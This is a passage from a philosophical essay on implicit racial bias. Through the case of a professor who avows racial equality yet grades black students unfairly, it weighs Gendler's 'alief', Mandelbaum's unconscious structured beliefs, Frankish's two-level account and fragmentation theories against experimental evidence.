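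Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that the Skywalk visitor believes the glass is safe, because the visitor departs only narrowly from that belief's profile, but he disagrees with her about Juliet. Gendler gives four signs of the visitor's belief: she says the glass is safe without hesitation, she would bet on it, she concludes it when she thinks through what her other beliefs imply, and her behavior as a whole fits it. By these signs, Juliet believes in equality much less clearly than the visitor believes the glass is safe. Juliet clearly shows the first sign, and she shows the third when she thinks about the research. The second is less clear, because she would presumably bet on equality as a general claim but would not pick a black student if she had to bet on which new student would write the best essay. Her behavior as a whole fits the belief even less well.

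### What the bias costs a committed egalitarian

Even if Gendler is right that Juliet's beliefs about race are exactly as she says, Juliet's aliefs would still leave her worse off, including in what she knows. Gendler describes three choices for people whose society violates their ideals. They can avoid learning about its racial patterns, change their ideals to fit the patterns, or use mental effort to suppress the associations that the patterns produce.

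The first drawback she describes is that people recognize faces of their own race more reliably than other faces. A 2001 review found this effect across almost 40 studies with more than 5,000 participants. One explanation is that a white viewer uses some of her attention to register that a face is black and so has less left for the features that distinguish it from others. But part of the effect probably comes from having seen fewer faces of other races, which has nothing to do with alief.

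The second harm is to the people a stereotype is about. In a 1995 experiment, Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave black and white students difficult verbal questions. When they described the test as a measure of ability, the black students did worse than white students with similar earlier scores. When they described it as a problem-solving exercise, the two groups did equally well. Gendler suggests that reminding people of a stereotype sets off an anxious alief, even if they think the stereotype is false, and that this alief makes them recheck answers they know. Later evidence for this "stereotype threat" is mixed. For example, Paulette Flore and colleagues found no effect on girls' mathematics scores in a 2018 study of about 2,000 Dutch students.

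The third harm affects people like Juliet. Jennifer Richeson and colleagues had white students talk to a black or a white student and then name the ink colors of printed color words, which requires ignoring the words' meanings. Those who had talked to a black student did worse on average, and the effect was larger for those with more biased IAT scores. Gendler's explanation is that suppressing an alief is tiring. This depends on the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it afterwards, but when Martin Hagger and colleagues tested that in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no effect.

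People could avoid some of these problems by refusing to learn how traits and social positions are distributed, but they would then reason badly. Gendler illustrates this with a case from a CIA training text. In some area, 85 percent of fighter planes are Vietnamese and 15 percent are Cambodian, and a pilot who identifies planes correctly 80 percent of the time reports a Cambodian one. Out of every 100 planes, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones, so the probability that his report is right is 12/(12 + 17), or about 41 percent. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare Cambodian planes are.

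Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that people sometimes ignore such figures on purpose. Their participants accepted insurers charging more in riskier neighborhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with race. Gendler concludes that it seems impossible to be both rational and fair in a society structured by race.

That conclusion is too strong in Juliet's case. Her black students write excellent essays as often as her other students do, so she would lose no accurate information if she stopped expecting less of them. Even when an association reflects real frequencies, it can lead people to overlook better evidence. In 1995, a woman at a Washington club handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, one of the club's few black members. Most of the black men there were attendants, as Gendler points out, but the attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin did not.

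### Do habits ignore evidence?

Gendler's account requires belief and alief to respond very differently to evidence, but Schwitzgebel thinks she exaggerates the difference. When he starts parking in a new lot, he may immediately begin leaving his office in a new direction without thinking about it. When someone tells him that "LOL" means "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", his spontaneous reactions to it change too. He also expects that Juliet's bias would eventually weaken if she met enough brilliant black people.

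The views people avow can resist contrary evidence. Juliet's egalitarianism is part of her politics, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give up the same view if good evidence against it appeared. People often reach a conclusion first and find reasons for it afterwards.

Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, adds experimental evidence on both sides of this comparison. In a gambling game that Antoine Bechara and colleagues designed, players drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money over time. Before players could report any difference between the decks, they began to prefer the good ones and to sweat slightly when about to draw from the bad ones. Most could explain their choices only after about 80 cards. Other researchers think the players knew more than the questions revealed, but they agree that people can choose well without a conscious judgment.

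Explicit attitudes, however, can shift for bad reasons. In a 1959 experiment, people spent an hour on tedious tasks and then took either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that the tasks had been fun. Those who took $1 later rated the tasks more favorably than those who took $20, apparently because $1 was too little to justify the lie. When Gawronski and Strack used a similar procedure in 2004, low payment changed people's explicit attitudes but not their implicit ones.

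Gendler can answer that she means belief *should* change with the evidence, so a liberal who ignored good evidence would still have a belief, though a defective one. This answers the point about avowals but not the one about habits, since Juliet's expectations of a particular student should also change with the evidence. Nagel suggests that Gendler could count automatic responses as beliefs when evidence produces them. It would then be harder for Gendler to equate what people believe with what they would say on reflection, and her reason for treating Juliet's avowals as what she believes would be weaker.

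### Is a new kind of state necessary?

Nagel also asks what the bundle explains that its parts do not. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop causes fear, which causes hesitation, and we could describe that sequence without the word "alief". Gendler answers that an alief leads to action without a desire, whereas a belief needs one. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go and get it only if they want beer. But perhaps the Skywalk visitor does have a relevant desire, to stay alive, and it is so strong that the appearance of danger alone triggers it.

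The association may explain little by itself, as fear of spiders shows. Nagel cites a study that found no significant difference between people with and without a spider phobia in how strongly they associated spiders with negative things, as measured by the IAT and a similar test. The researchers concluded that people without the phobia override the association. Gendler could accept this and say that everyone has the alief but only some people can control it. She would then need to explain what gives them that control, which Nagel points out she leaves largely open. The same question arises if two professors know the same stereotype but only one of them grades unfairly.

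Other philosophers have tried to explain implicit bias with states that we already recognize. In *Biased by Our Imaginings* (2019), Ema Sullivan-Bissett proposes that biases are unconscious imaginings. We can imagine things that we know to be false, and imagining them can frighten us or affect what we do. If imaginings can be unconscious, Gendler's argument from the "not poison" label becomes less convincing, because participants might imagine cyanide without realizing it. However, we can usually choose what to imagine, whereas Juliet does not choose her reactions.

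Bence Nanay, in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery* (2021), suggests that implicit bias is mental imagery instead, meaning perceptual processing that sensory input does not directly trigger. Such imagery can be involuntary and unconscious, and it is neither a mere association nor a propositional attitude. When Juliet sees a black student, for example, she might involuntarily picture him struggling with a question. Nanay argues that his view explains why picturing something that contradicts a stereotype is among the more effective ways to reduce bias. His proposal fits reactions to faces more easily than it fits Juliet's judgment of an argument in an essay.

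### Mandelbaum's dilemma

In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2013) asks whether the representation in an alief has a propositional structure. Gendler leaves this open, and Mandelbaum argues that either answer creates a problem for her account.

If it does, an alief looks like a belief with its usual effects. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed also feels afraid and gets ready to run. Beliefs can also be unconscious and triggered by a person's surroundings. Nothing in Gendler's definition would then distinguish an alief from a belief.

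Mandelbaum thinks an alief cannot explain what people do if its content is only a series of associated ideas. Gendler gives the content of the alief in the bottle studies as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", but on his view this series does not explain why a participant would avoid the bottle rather than the window. He contrasts this case with a priming study in which people who had held a warm cup of coffee were friendlier in general, not towards the cup. (Dermot Lynott and colleagues failed to reproduce that effect in 2014, but Mandelbaum's point does not depend on it.) He says that to explain why the fear concerns this bottle, we need something like the thought "that is cyanide", which has a propositional structure.

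Gendler could reply that a feeling can be directed at whatever set it off without any such thought. For example, a dog that burned its nose on a stove will avoid the stove but not the rest of the kitchen. Mandelbaum could answer that the dog has a simple belief about the stove, so the example does little to settle the dispute.

Mandelbaum also argues that people draw inferences from these states. Fans will pay a lot for clothing that a celebrity has worn, but much less if someone has washed it since. They don't dislike clean clothes, so a negative association with washing cannot explain the lower price. He thinks they unconsciously reason that some of the celebrity's essence was in the cloth and washed out, although they would deny believing this. An association could not serve as a premise in that reasoning. The example is not conclusive, since a fan might openly prefer an unwashed souvenir,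 but Juliet's behavior raises a similar problem for Gendler. Her doubts concern a particular applicant, and they affect how much evidence she wants before she thinks him intelligent.

Mandelbaum says he would be persuaded that alief is a distinct state if someone found an alief with a propositional structure that stayed the same while new evidence changed the person's beliefs. Even then, the contrast with belief might be small, because beliefs can also survive strong evidence against them. For example, members of doomsday cults have become more convinced after the predicted date passed. His later work also draws on experiments in which arguments changed implicit attitudes, which Gendler's account would not lead us to expect. Mandelbaum suspects that an ordinary belief holds Rozin's participants back, though it is unconscious, they did not acquire it through reasoning, and it contradicts what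 they say they believe.

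## Mandelbaum: the bias is an unconscious belief

In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, Mandelbaum (2014) proposes that implicit biases come from structured beliefs, his term for unconscious beliefs with a propositional structure. On this view, Juliet unknowingly reasons from a belief that black people are less intelligent.

Most psychologists who study implicit bias take it to be an association, and Mandelbaum spends most of the paper arguing that they are wrong. He offers his own theory more tentatively, and says he would be happy if readers just became more skeptical of the associative theory.

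### How to tell whether a bias is an association

Psychologists use the word "association" for a way of learning, a way of thinking and a way of storing information. Mandelbaum thinks much of the support for the associative theory comes from confusing the three.

Associative learning is learning from things that occur together, as when a pigeon gets food each time it pecks a bar. In an associative transition, one thought follows another out of habit. Someone who usually goes to the pub at ten may think "it is ten o'clock" and then "I should go to the pub". Both thoughts have a propositional structure, but the first gives him no reason to go. An associative structure, like the link between salt and pepper, does not contain a claim.

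People can acquire an associative structure without repeated pairings, since a single bout of food poisoning can put someone off a dish for years. Repeated pairings can also give people a propositional structure. Mandelbaum retells a story, probably apocryphal, about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students shuffled their papers whenever he wrote on the right side of the board. From these pairings, Skinner could have learned to connect two complete thoughts, one about where he was writing and the other about how restless his class was. So even if Juliet picked up her bias by growing up around a stereotype, as Gendler supposes, it could still be a belief.

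Mandelbaum therefore asks how people can lose a bias, rather than how they acquire it. He recognizes two ways of changing an associative structure. Extinction means presenting one of the linked things without the other, for example by letting the pigeon peck without giving it food. Counterconditioning means pairing a thing that people like or dislike with something that produces the opposite feeling. Argument does neither, so if a bell makes you hungry because it used to ring before dinner, hearing good reasons not to be hungry won't make you any less hungry.

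His argument then has three steps:

1. If an implicit attitude is an association, only extinction or counterconditioning can change it.
2. Arguments and evidence change some implicit attitudes, and they do not do so by extinction or counterconditioning.
3. Those implicit attitudes are therefore not associations.

An attitude is reasons-responsive if it responds to arguments or evidence, and not only to repeated pairing. To show that an implicit attitude is reasons-responsive, Mandelbaum needs only some cases in which an argument changes it. Cases in which repeated pairing changes it would not show that it is an association, because pairing can change beliefs too. If Juliet met one brilliant black student after another, for example, she would be getting evidence as well as pairings.

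Mandelbaum draws his evidence from studies of race, vegetables and imaginary tribes, and treats the indirect measures as interchangeable. He admits that this is an idealization, since scores on different measures often correlate poorly.

### The enemy of a disliked person

In *Cognitive consistency and the formation of interpersonal attitudes*, Gawronski, Walther and Blank (2005) studied how people judge a stranger when they know who likes or dislikes him. They showed participants a photo of one stranger, say Adam, with statements about him that were all favorable or all unfavorable. They then introduced a second stranger, Ben, and said whether Adam liked or disliked him. After several such pairs, the participants completed an indirect measure of their attitudes to everyone they had seen.

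If implicit attitudes only add up good and bad feelings, Ben gets +1 or −1 for Adam's character and another +1 or −1 for whether Adam likes him. People who reason that a bad man's enemy is probably all right are in effect multiplying the two numbers instead.

| What participants learn | Adding the feelings | Drawing an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Adam is good and likes Ben | 1 + 1 = 2, so they like Ben | 1 × 1 = 1, so they like Ben |
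| Adam is good and dislikes Ben | 1 − 1 = 0, so they are neutral | 1 × (−1) = −1, so they dislike Ben |
| Adam is bad and likes Ben | −1 + 1 = 0, so they are neutral | (−1) × 1 = −1, so they dislike Ben |
| Adam is bad and dislikes Ben | −1 − 1 = −2, so they dislike Ben | (−1) × (−1) = 1, so they like Ben |

The two predictions differ most in the bottom row. The associative prediction had some support, because Walther (2002) had found that dislike of one person can spread to others who merely appear alongside him. But in Gawronski and colleagues' first experiment, both explicit and implicit attitudes matched the right-hand column. When people had learned to dislike Adam and heard that he disliked Ben, they liked Ben.

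Such judgments can rest on ordinary reasoning. Aronson and Cope (1968), in *My enemy's enemy is my friend*, point out that if someone dislikes my enemy, I might assume that he shares my reasons and that we agree about other things too. An associationist could suggest that something inhibits the bad feeling about Ben. Mandelbaum replies that this would explain why people don't dislike Ben, but not why they like him.

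The order of the information matters, however. In the second experiment, participants first learned how one neutral stranger felt about another, and only then learned something good or bad about one of the two. The results looked additive, and a third experiment reproduced both patterns. In 2009, Langer, Walther and colleagues found a similar limit in *When Linking is Stronger Than Thinking*. When they later changed people's opinion of Adam, opinions of Ben moved in the same direction, whether Adam liked him or not.

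This is awkward for Mandelbaum, because "Adam is cruel" and "Adam dislikes Ben" support the same conclusion about Ben in either order. He answers that order can affect what people remember and notice, and that associationists still can't explain the first experiment. His answer is a fair defense of his claim that implicit attitudes are not just sums of feelings. It gives less support to his claim that they are beliefs, since we would expect people to keep drawing conclusions from beliefs they have already stored.

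The inference may also have been conscious. Participants could have consciously decided that Ben sounded decent, and that judgment could have affected the indirect measure. *The TAR effect* reports something similar for a related finding, that people who dislike others come to be disliked themselves. Changes in explicit attitudes fully accounted for the changes on implicit measures. But *Balanced Identity in the Minimal Groups Paradigm* describes four experiments that randomly assigned people to new groups. How much they liked themselves, identified with the group and liked the group were immediately consistent with one another, but only on implicit measures. So it isn't clear how much of this reasoning is unconscious.

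### Good arguments, bad arguments and other people's opinions

Mandelbaum's next example is a 2009 study by Pablo Briñol and colleagues, who gave students arguments for hiring more African American professors. One group read strong arguments, for instance that the university would get more and better professors without raising tuition and that classes would shrink by 25 percent. The other read weak ones, such as that the university would look trendy and that its current professors would have more time for themselves. On a race IAT afterwards, the students who read the strong arguments showed more positive attitudes towards African Americans.

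The two messages mentioned African American professors equally often, and both included something positive about hiring them. Mandelbaum argues that if only the pairing mattered, the weak arguments should have worked too. Briñol and colleagues found the same difference with vegetables. Students' scores improved after they read that vegetables have more vitamins than most supplements, but not after they read that vegetables are becoming popular at weddings because they look beautiful on plates.

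However, the strong arguments may have paired black professors with better things, even though both messages were equally repetitive. Students probably care more about small classes than about a trendy university. It is also unclear which belief the arguments changed. A reader could accept that hiring more professors would make classes smaller without changing her beliefs about black people's abilities.

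Another study Mandelbaum cites is harder to explain in terms of attractive pairings. In 2009, Gregory Maio and colleagues showed people slogans and weak arguments for multiculturalism, including the claim that young people rate their friendships with ethnic immigrants as 4 percent more satisfying than other friendships. The material was full of positive words, yet people who had been ambivalent about multiculturalism became more negative towards ethnic minorities. Mandelbaum suggests that they assumed they were seeing the best arguments available and unconsciously concluded there were no good ones.

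People also treat the opinions of others as evidence. Sechrist and Stangor (2001), in *Perceived consensus influences intergroup behavior and stereotype accessibility*, studied what happens when people learn whether others share their views of a group. According to Mandelbaum, they used a questionnaire to divide white students into a more and a less prejudiced group. They told half of each group that 81 percent of students at their college agreed with them, and the other half that most disagreed. Each student then went into a waiting room where a black person working with the experimenters was already sitting, and the experimenters recorded how far away the student sat.

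When students thought their peers agreed with them, the prejudiced students sat further away and the unprejudiced students sat closer. Mandelbaum argues that feelings alone cannot explain this. Agreement is pleasant, so it should have made the prejudiced students feel better and sit closer. An associationist also can't explain the result by saying that happy people stereotype more, because then the unprejudiced students would have sat further away too.

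But people choose where to sit partly deliberately, and Sechrist and Stangor found that the feedback changed people's attitudes as well as their behavior. A prejudiced student who heard that others agreed with him may have felt freer to act on views he already admitted to. Their second experiment is less open to this objection because it measured how quickly people responded to stereotypical words after a reminder of African Americans. Prejudiced students responded faster when they thought their peers shared their views.

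The study still provides little evidence about Juliet's case. Its prejudiced participants had expressed their prejudice on a questionnaire, so their reactions were consistent with their stated views.

### One supposition against 240 pairings

The last of Mandelbaum's four main examples comes closest to testing reasoning directly against conditioning. In *Easier Done Than Undone*, Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) invented two tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites, so that nobody could already have an attitude towards them. Their first participants were 46 girls at a school in Southampton. The analysis included only 32 of them, because the other 14 mixed up which tribe was the good one.

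Some of the girls sorted names such as "Eskannif" and "Neenolup" by tribe in 240 trials. A word such as "barbaric" or "benevolent" appeared for a fifth of a second just before each name, always a bad word for one tribe and a good word for the other. Others read a graphic story in which one tribe massacred the other. The rest only had to suppose that one tribe was peaceful and civilized and the other violent and savage.

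All the girls then took an IAT, and the researchers found no significant difference between the three methods. Mandelbaum argues that if the IAT measured the strength of an association, 240 pairings should have had a much larger effect than a short instruction. He thinks all the girls had instead formed the same belief about which tribe was bad.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Only 13 girls did the supposing, 10 did the sorting and 9 read the story, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. They had also told the girls who did the sorting that the flashed words described the tribes' characters, which gave those girls a claim to believe as well as a set of pairings. Mandelbaum can accept that, but the experiment therefore didn't show what pairings do by themselves.

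It is also odd to say that the girls *believed* the Niffites were savage when they had only agreed to suppose it. Mandelbaum has argued elsewhere that people automatically believe whatever they entertain and can reject it only afterwards. But someone who thinks supposing is different from believing could conclude that a state with a propositional structure produced the scores, but not that the state was a belief.

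A second experiment, with 64 students in the final analysis, gives him better evidence. Gregg and colleagues first taught all the students to prefer one of two other tribes, the Jebbians and the Haasians, by having them read the story and do the 240 trials. Half the students then repeated the procedure for the Niffites and Luupites. The other half only had to suppose that these were equivalent to the tribes they already knew. Both halves showed about equally strong preferences on the IAT.

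The students who were asked to suppose the equivalence had never seen the new names paired with good or bad words. They seem to have reasoned that the Jebbians are cruel, the Niffites are equivalent to the Jebbians, and so the Niffites are cruel. An associationist could propose a chain of links from "Niffite" to "Jebbian" to "cruel", but would have to explain how a brief instruction made the chain as effective as a second full round of training.

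Gregg and colleagues then tried to reverse newly formed preferences, with much less success. In their third experiment, they told some students that a programming error had swapped the tribes' characters and asked them to suppose the opposite of what they had learned. These students' stated preferences reversed, but their IAT scores still favored the same tribe as before, and the drop in that preference was not statistically significant.

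In the fourth experiment, some students supposed that the tribes had swapped characters over time and read a brief reason why. Others read a long, vivid story in which the aggressors overthrew their dictators and tried to make amends, while their former victims turned to terrorism. A control group read about the region's plants and animals. Stated preferences again reversed in the first two groups. IAT preferences weakened but did not reverse among those who supposed the change, and did not weaken among those who read the story.

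Mandelbaum says that here a logical intervention worked better than intensive counterconditioning. But the students who read the long story read a detailed account of how the tribes had changed; they didn't see the tribes' names repeatedly paired with new words. The account was as close to evidence as anything in the experiment. If the students' implicit attitudes were beliefs that followed the evidence, the story should have worked at least as well as the supposition.

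Gregg and colleagues conclude that implicit preferences are easier to create than to undo, just as you can't stop seeing the Dalmatian in a picture of scattered blotches once you have seen it. Mandelbaum reports that Jeremy Cone and Yarrow Dunham later replicated the main findings, and that supposition eliminated the bias but didn't reverse it. Still, reasoning seems much more effective at producing an implicit attitude towards strangers than at removing one, and Juliet's may be even harder to remove because she has had it for years.

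### What structured beliefs do

Mandelbaum calls these states beliefs because it seems they can serve as premises, lead to action when they combine with desires, and change in response to evidence. His example is BLACK MALES ARE DANGEROUS (philosophers use capitals for the structure of a thought). Someone who unconsciously believes this and wants to avoid danger will tend to sit further from a black man in a waiting room. Mandelbaum says choosing a seat isn't a reflex like a knee jerk, even if the person never thinks about the choice.

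Juliet's behavior has a similar explanation. If she believes that black people are less intelligent, she will infer that a particular black applicant is probably less intelligent than the others. She will then need more evidence to be convinced that he is clever, as anyone does before accepting something that seems unlikely. The same belief explains her surprise at a black student's excellent essay and her low expectation of wit from a cashier. Mandelbaum thus traces all the reactions that Schwitzgebel lists as parts of a profile to this one belief.

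On Mandelbaum's view, Juliet can have the belief without endorsing it. Some philosophers would object that a state she rejects cannot be a belief, because beliefs must aim at the truth or meet some other standard of rationality. Mandelbaum allows them to call it a "structured thought" instead, since his argument that the bias is not an association doesn't depend on the name. Neil Levy, for example, agrees that implicit attitudes are more than associations but denies that they are beliefs.

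Juliet can have some idea of what is going on even if her belief is unconscious. She may feel uneasy without being aware of the belief behind her unease. She might even notice the thought that a student is slow without knowing whether she believes it or merely fears it. Mandelbaum's view is therefore compatible with the finding that people can partly predict their own IAT scores.

He also accepts that the mind contains associations, some of which come from beliefs. If you often think that ten o'clock is a good time for a beer, you will start to associate ten o'clock with beer. He calls this a "piggybacking" association and expects it to come back if someone removes it but leaves the belief in place. That would explain why retraining people's associations might achieve little.

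But associationists can use the same idea. An argument might change a conscious belief, which might then create new associations that the IAT detects. In that case, the experiments would show that reasoning can produce implicit attitudes, but not that those attitudes are beliefs. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, examines how far such studies can settle this question.

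Mandelbaum cites a 1970 study by Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett to show that reasoning can be entirely unconscious. Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo, telling some that it would arouse them and others that it would calm them. Those who expected to be aroused fell asleep sooner. Mandelbaum thinks they blamed the pill for their usual bedtime anxiety, whereas the others reasoned that they must be very anxious if they felt this way after a calming pill. But Kellogg and Baron found the opposite effect in 1975, so the study is weak support for such a general claim.

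### Stubborn beliefs

People cling to beliefs too, as the doomsday cults did when their predictions failed. Mandelbaum therefore thinks many people are wrong to infer that implicit attitudes are associations from how slowly they change.

That response is irrational, but it is a response to what the failed prediction means. A person has to understand that an event counts against his view before he can feel threatened by it and explain it away. An association can't respond to evidence at all, even irrationally. Mandelbaum concludes that one successful argument can show that an attitude is a structured belief, but that failed arguments, however many, don't settle whether it is one.

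The distinction is sound, but it makes Mandelbaum's theory hard to test. When argument changes an implicit attitude, he counts that as support, and when argument fails, he can say that the belief is one that resists argument. To make the theory testable, he needs to say in advance which beliefs will resist argument.

He does offer the rule of thumb that beliefs that matter greatly to a person change slowly and not very rationally, whereas beliefs she doesn't identify with can sometimes change at once, even if she is confident of them. This fits the imaginary tribes in Gregg and colleagues' first two experiments, but not Juliet. She is ashamed of the idea that black people are less intelligent and doesn't identify with it, so by this rule it should be one of her easier beliefs to change.

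### Frankish: a basic belief and a commitment

Keith Frankish also thinks that a person like Juliet has a biased belief, but he gives her avowal a larger role. In *Playing Double* (2016), he distinguishes two levels of belief. We form basic beliefs without deciding to, and they guide most of what we do without our having to think about them. Our conscious beliefs are commitments to use certain claims as premises in conscious reasoning.

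On this account, Juliet made such a commitment when she finished reading the research on race and intelligence. She has kept to it in debates, where she has to think about the question. But the commitment did not remove her basic belief that black people are less intelligent, and that belief guides her when she marks essays while concentrating on their arguments.

A commitment also needs support from the basic level. Juliet will act on hers only if she believes she has made it, wants to keep it, and that desire is stronger than whatever else is motivating her at the time. This explains why she can read a black student's comments generously when she makes an effort but can't keep that up all day.

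Mandelbaum comes close to this view when he says that unconscious beliefs and conscious judgments are different kinds of thing, although people call both "beliefs". He disagrees with Frankish about what unconscious beliefs are. Frankish, like Schwitzgebel, thinks a basic belief is a set of dispositions, and that the mind need not store a separate representation for each belief. Mandelbaum thinks that only a stored representation with the right structure can explain the inferences people draw.

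One difficulty for Frankish is that people can commit themselves to a premise they don't believe. A defense lawyer may reason throughout a trial from the premise that her client is innocent while privately thinking him guilty. Juliet's commitment is wider, since she relies on the premise of equality whenever she is trying to find the truth, not just when her job requires it. That may be enough to make it a belief, but Schwitzgebel would presumably still call it a judgment.

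Frankish can explain why Juliet's bias survives her change of mind, since on his view she changed a commitment but not her basic belief. Mandelbaum finds this harder to explain because of the experiments he relies on. If a one-line supposition can give people an implicit attitude towards the Niffites, and a good argument can improve their attitude to vegetables, then Juliet's years of reading and arguing about race should have removed her bias long ago. He notes that explicit and implicit attitudes look more alike when researchers make the two kinds of test more similar, as Keith Payne and colleagues did in 2008, but a gap remained even then. His main answer is that the mind is fragmented and can store many copies of the same belief, so an argument may correct one and leave the others unchanged.

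## Fragmentation: she holds both contents in separate stores

The idea of a fragmented mind predates Mandelbaum's use of it and at first had nothing to do with prejudice. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis reported that he used to believe three things about Princeton: that Nassau Street runs roughly east–west, that the railroad tracks run roughly north–south, and that the street and the tracks are roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis had never considered them together.

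Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how such a person would behave. If someone asks him on Nassau Street which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. He doesn't act in either place as if Princeton had an impossible shape, and it is hard to say what acting that way would involve. Egan therefore credits Lewis with two consistent sets of beliefs instead of one contradictory set. In both sets the street and the tracks are parallel, but in one they run east–west and in the other north–south. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's comparison of belief to an atlas from which a person picks different maps for different trips.

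Each of these sets is a fragment. Juliet would similarly use one fragment when she argues and another, with the opposite content, when she grades.

She can show both attitudes in the same minute, so switching between places isn't enough to describe her. Egan allows for this with a case adapted from Robert Stalnaker. Ron plays chess expertly in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but awful advice about their own games. One fragment guides his moves while another guides his advice.

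Fragmentation is attractive because it allows both halves of Juliet's behavior to come from beliefs. Anyone who thinks that a person has a single consistent set of beliefs has to explain part of her behavior another way, as Gendler does with alief. But grading an essay is a deliberate act, and we normally explain deliberate acts by what people believe. A friend of Egan's was watching a movie when a storm cut the power to his house, so he went upstairs to check his email on his computer, even though he knew it ran on the same electricity. He went upstairs deliberately, and the simplest explanation is that he failed to use something he believed.

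Aronowitz (2023), reviewing the book *The Fragmented Mind*, finds that fragmentationists are deeply divided over what a fragment is. Some think that having fragments is just behaving in ways that are best explained by more than one set of beliefs. Others think a fragment is a real part of the mind that forms at a particular time and may exist even if it contradicts nothing else in the mind.

### Access tables

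Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, belong to the first group. They begin with the reverse phone book, which hackers prized in the early 1980s. It had the same listings as an ordinary phone book but sorted them by number, so a hacker who had only a number could find the name in seconds. With an ordinary phone book, he might have had to read hundreds of pages.

What a person remembers can depend on the question they are asked. Elga and Rayo's character Jack rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't say. If we say he believes that she lives there, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to specify what information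 a person can use in each situation.

They do this with an access table. The left column lists situations in which the person has to do something, and the right column lists the information that she can use immediately in each. The information may be false. Part of Juliet's table might look like this:

| Situation | Information she can use immediately |
|---|---|
| Debating race and intelligence | The races are equally intelligent, and the research supports this |
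| Grading essays under time pressure | Black students tend to write weaker essays |
| Deciding which job applicants to look at closely | A black applicant is less likely to be brilliant |
| Meeting a black cashier | He probably won't say anything witty |
| Checking whether she has been fair to a black student | The races are equally intelligent, and she tends to forget it |

The table, together with her desires, predicts what she will do. Elga and Rayo prefer a version in which each row contains degrees of confidence. A rational person then does whatever has the highest expected value according to the row for her present situation.

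Suppose Juliet has to decide whether to read an applicant's writing sample. Reading it costs her 1 unit of effort, and finding a brilliant applicant is worth 10. In the hiring row, her confidence that an applicant is brilliant is 0.2 if he is white and 0.05 if he is black:

- White applicant: 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so she reads the sample.
- Black applicant: 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so she doesn't.

In the debating row, both numbers are 0.2. If a colleague asked her during a debate whether a committee should read the black applicant's sample, she would sincerely say yes. According to the table, she acts reasonably on the information available to her in each situation, although the information in the hiring row is false.

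The table also predicts that changing the task alone can change her judgment. If she stops halfway through a pile of essays to ask herself whether she is being fair, she moves from the second row to the fifth and may raise a grade. When she goes back to grading quickly, she returns to the second row, which would explain why her generous readings don't last. The table can also answer Schwitzgebel's question about what she believes while she is mowing the lawn. Her attitude to race is the whole table, which does not change when she starts mowing.

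Among other things, it doesn't explain how the rows came to differ. Juliet read the research once, and it changed what she says in debates but not how she grades. Egan points out that a model of a fragmented mind should specify which evidence each fragment responds to, as well as what it contains and when the person uses it. If every fragment took in all new evidence, the fragments would gradually become alike. We could add a third column showing that the research affected only the first and last rows, but we would still have to explain why.

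The table also doesn't explain why time pressure matters. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave this out because they want access tables to be neutral about how a mind is built. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, could have the same table as Juliet whatever is inside his head. Critics see this neutrality as a weakness. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that philosophers who talk of fragments usually aren't referring to anything psychologically real.

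We also have to decide how many rows to include. With a separate row for each cashier and each day of the week, we could fit a table to any behavior, and it would only list what Juliet does. Elga and Rayo recommend using enough rows to account for as much of her rational behavior as possible, but few enough to describe it systematically. This is sensible, though it doesn't settle whether "grading" and "grading under time pressure" should be one row or two.

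Aronowitz objects that access tables treat all changes of situation alike. One of Egan's examples is Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. Egan says the two questions require the same information. Aronowitz replies that the second question supplies the name, so anyone would find it easier. An access table lists such differences as facts about Lucille, so it doesn't show how much her surroundings contribute. Juliet's table could have the same problem if most people in her position would respond to a new class as she does.

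An access table also resembles the list of tendencies that Schwitzgebel would draw up for Juliet, and Egan thinks it an interesting question how different the two approaches are. One difference is that Schwitzgebel thinks she only partly matches each of two profiles, while every row of Elga and Rayo's table assigns her a complete state of mind.

### Separate stores and many copies

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the bolder claim that human memory really does contain separate stores, which a person can access independently. They contrast this with the "web of belief", in which all of a person's beliefs form one connected network, so a change to any of them can affect the rest.

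On their account, a contradiction within a fragment triggers a process that removes it, but a contradiction between two fragments need not. New evidence normally changes only one fragment at a time. Several fragments can contain copies of the same belief, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change.

Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, the experimenter keeps ringing the bell without giving food, and the dog eventually stops salivating. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again. The same thing happens with people. They think that what the dog learned in the second room did not change the fragment it had formed in the first.

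A 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert is closer to Juliet's case. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. They read in the fifth that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were stored where the fire began, and in the next that this was wrong. Ten minutes later, they answered questions about the fire. Over 90 percent remembered the correction, yet 90 percent still referred to the paint or the gas at least once. When asked about the toxic fumes, for instance, one person mentioned burning paint. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the participants had stored the claim in one fragment and its correction in another, and that different questions led them to draw on different fragments.

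Juliet similarly remembers what the research shows when someone asks about it, but relies on the opposite idea when she judges an essay. But the fire experiment has another explanation. People want to know what caused a fire, and the correction took away the only cause they had been given. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the paint and gas when the messages supplied a different cause.

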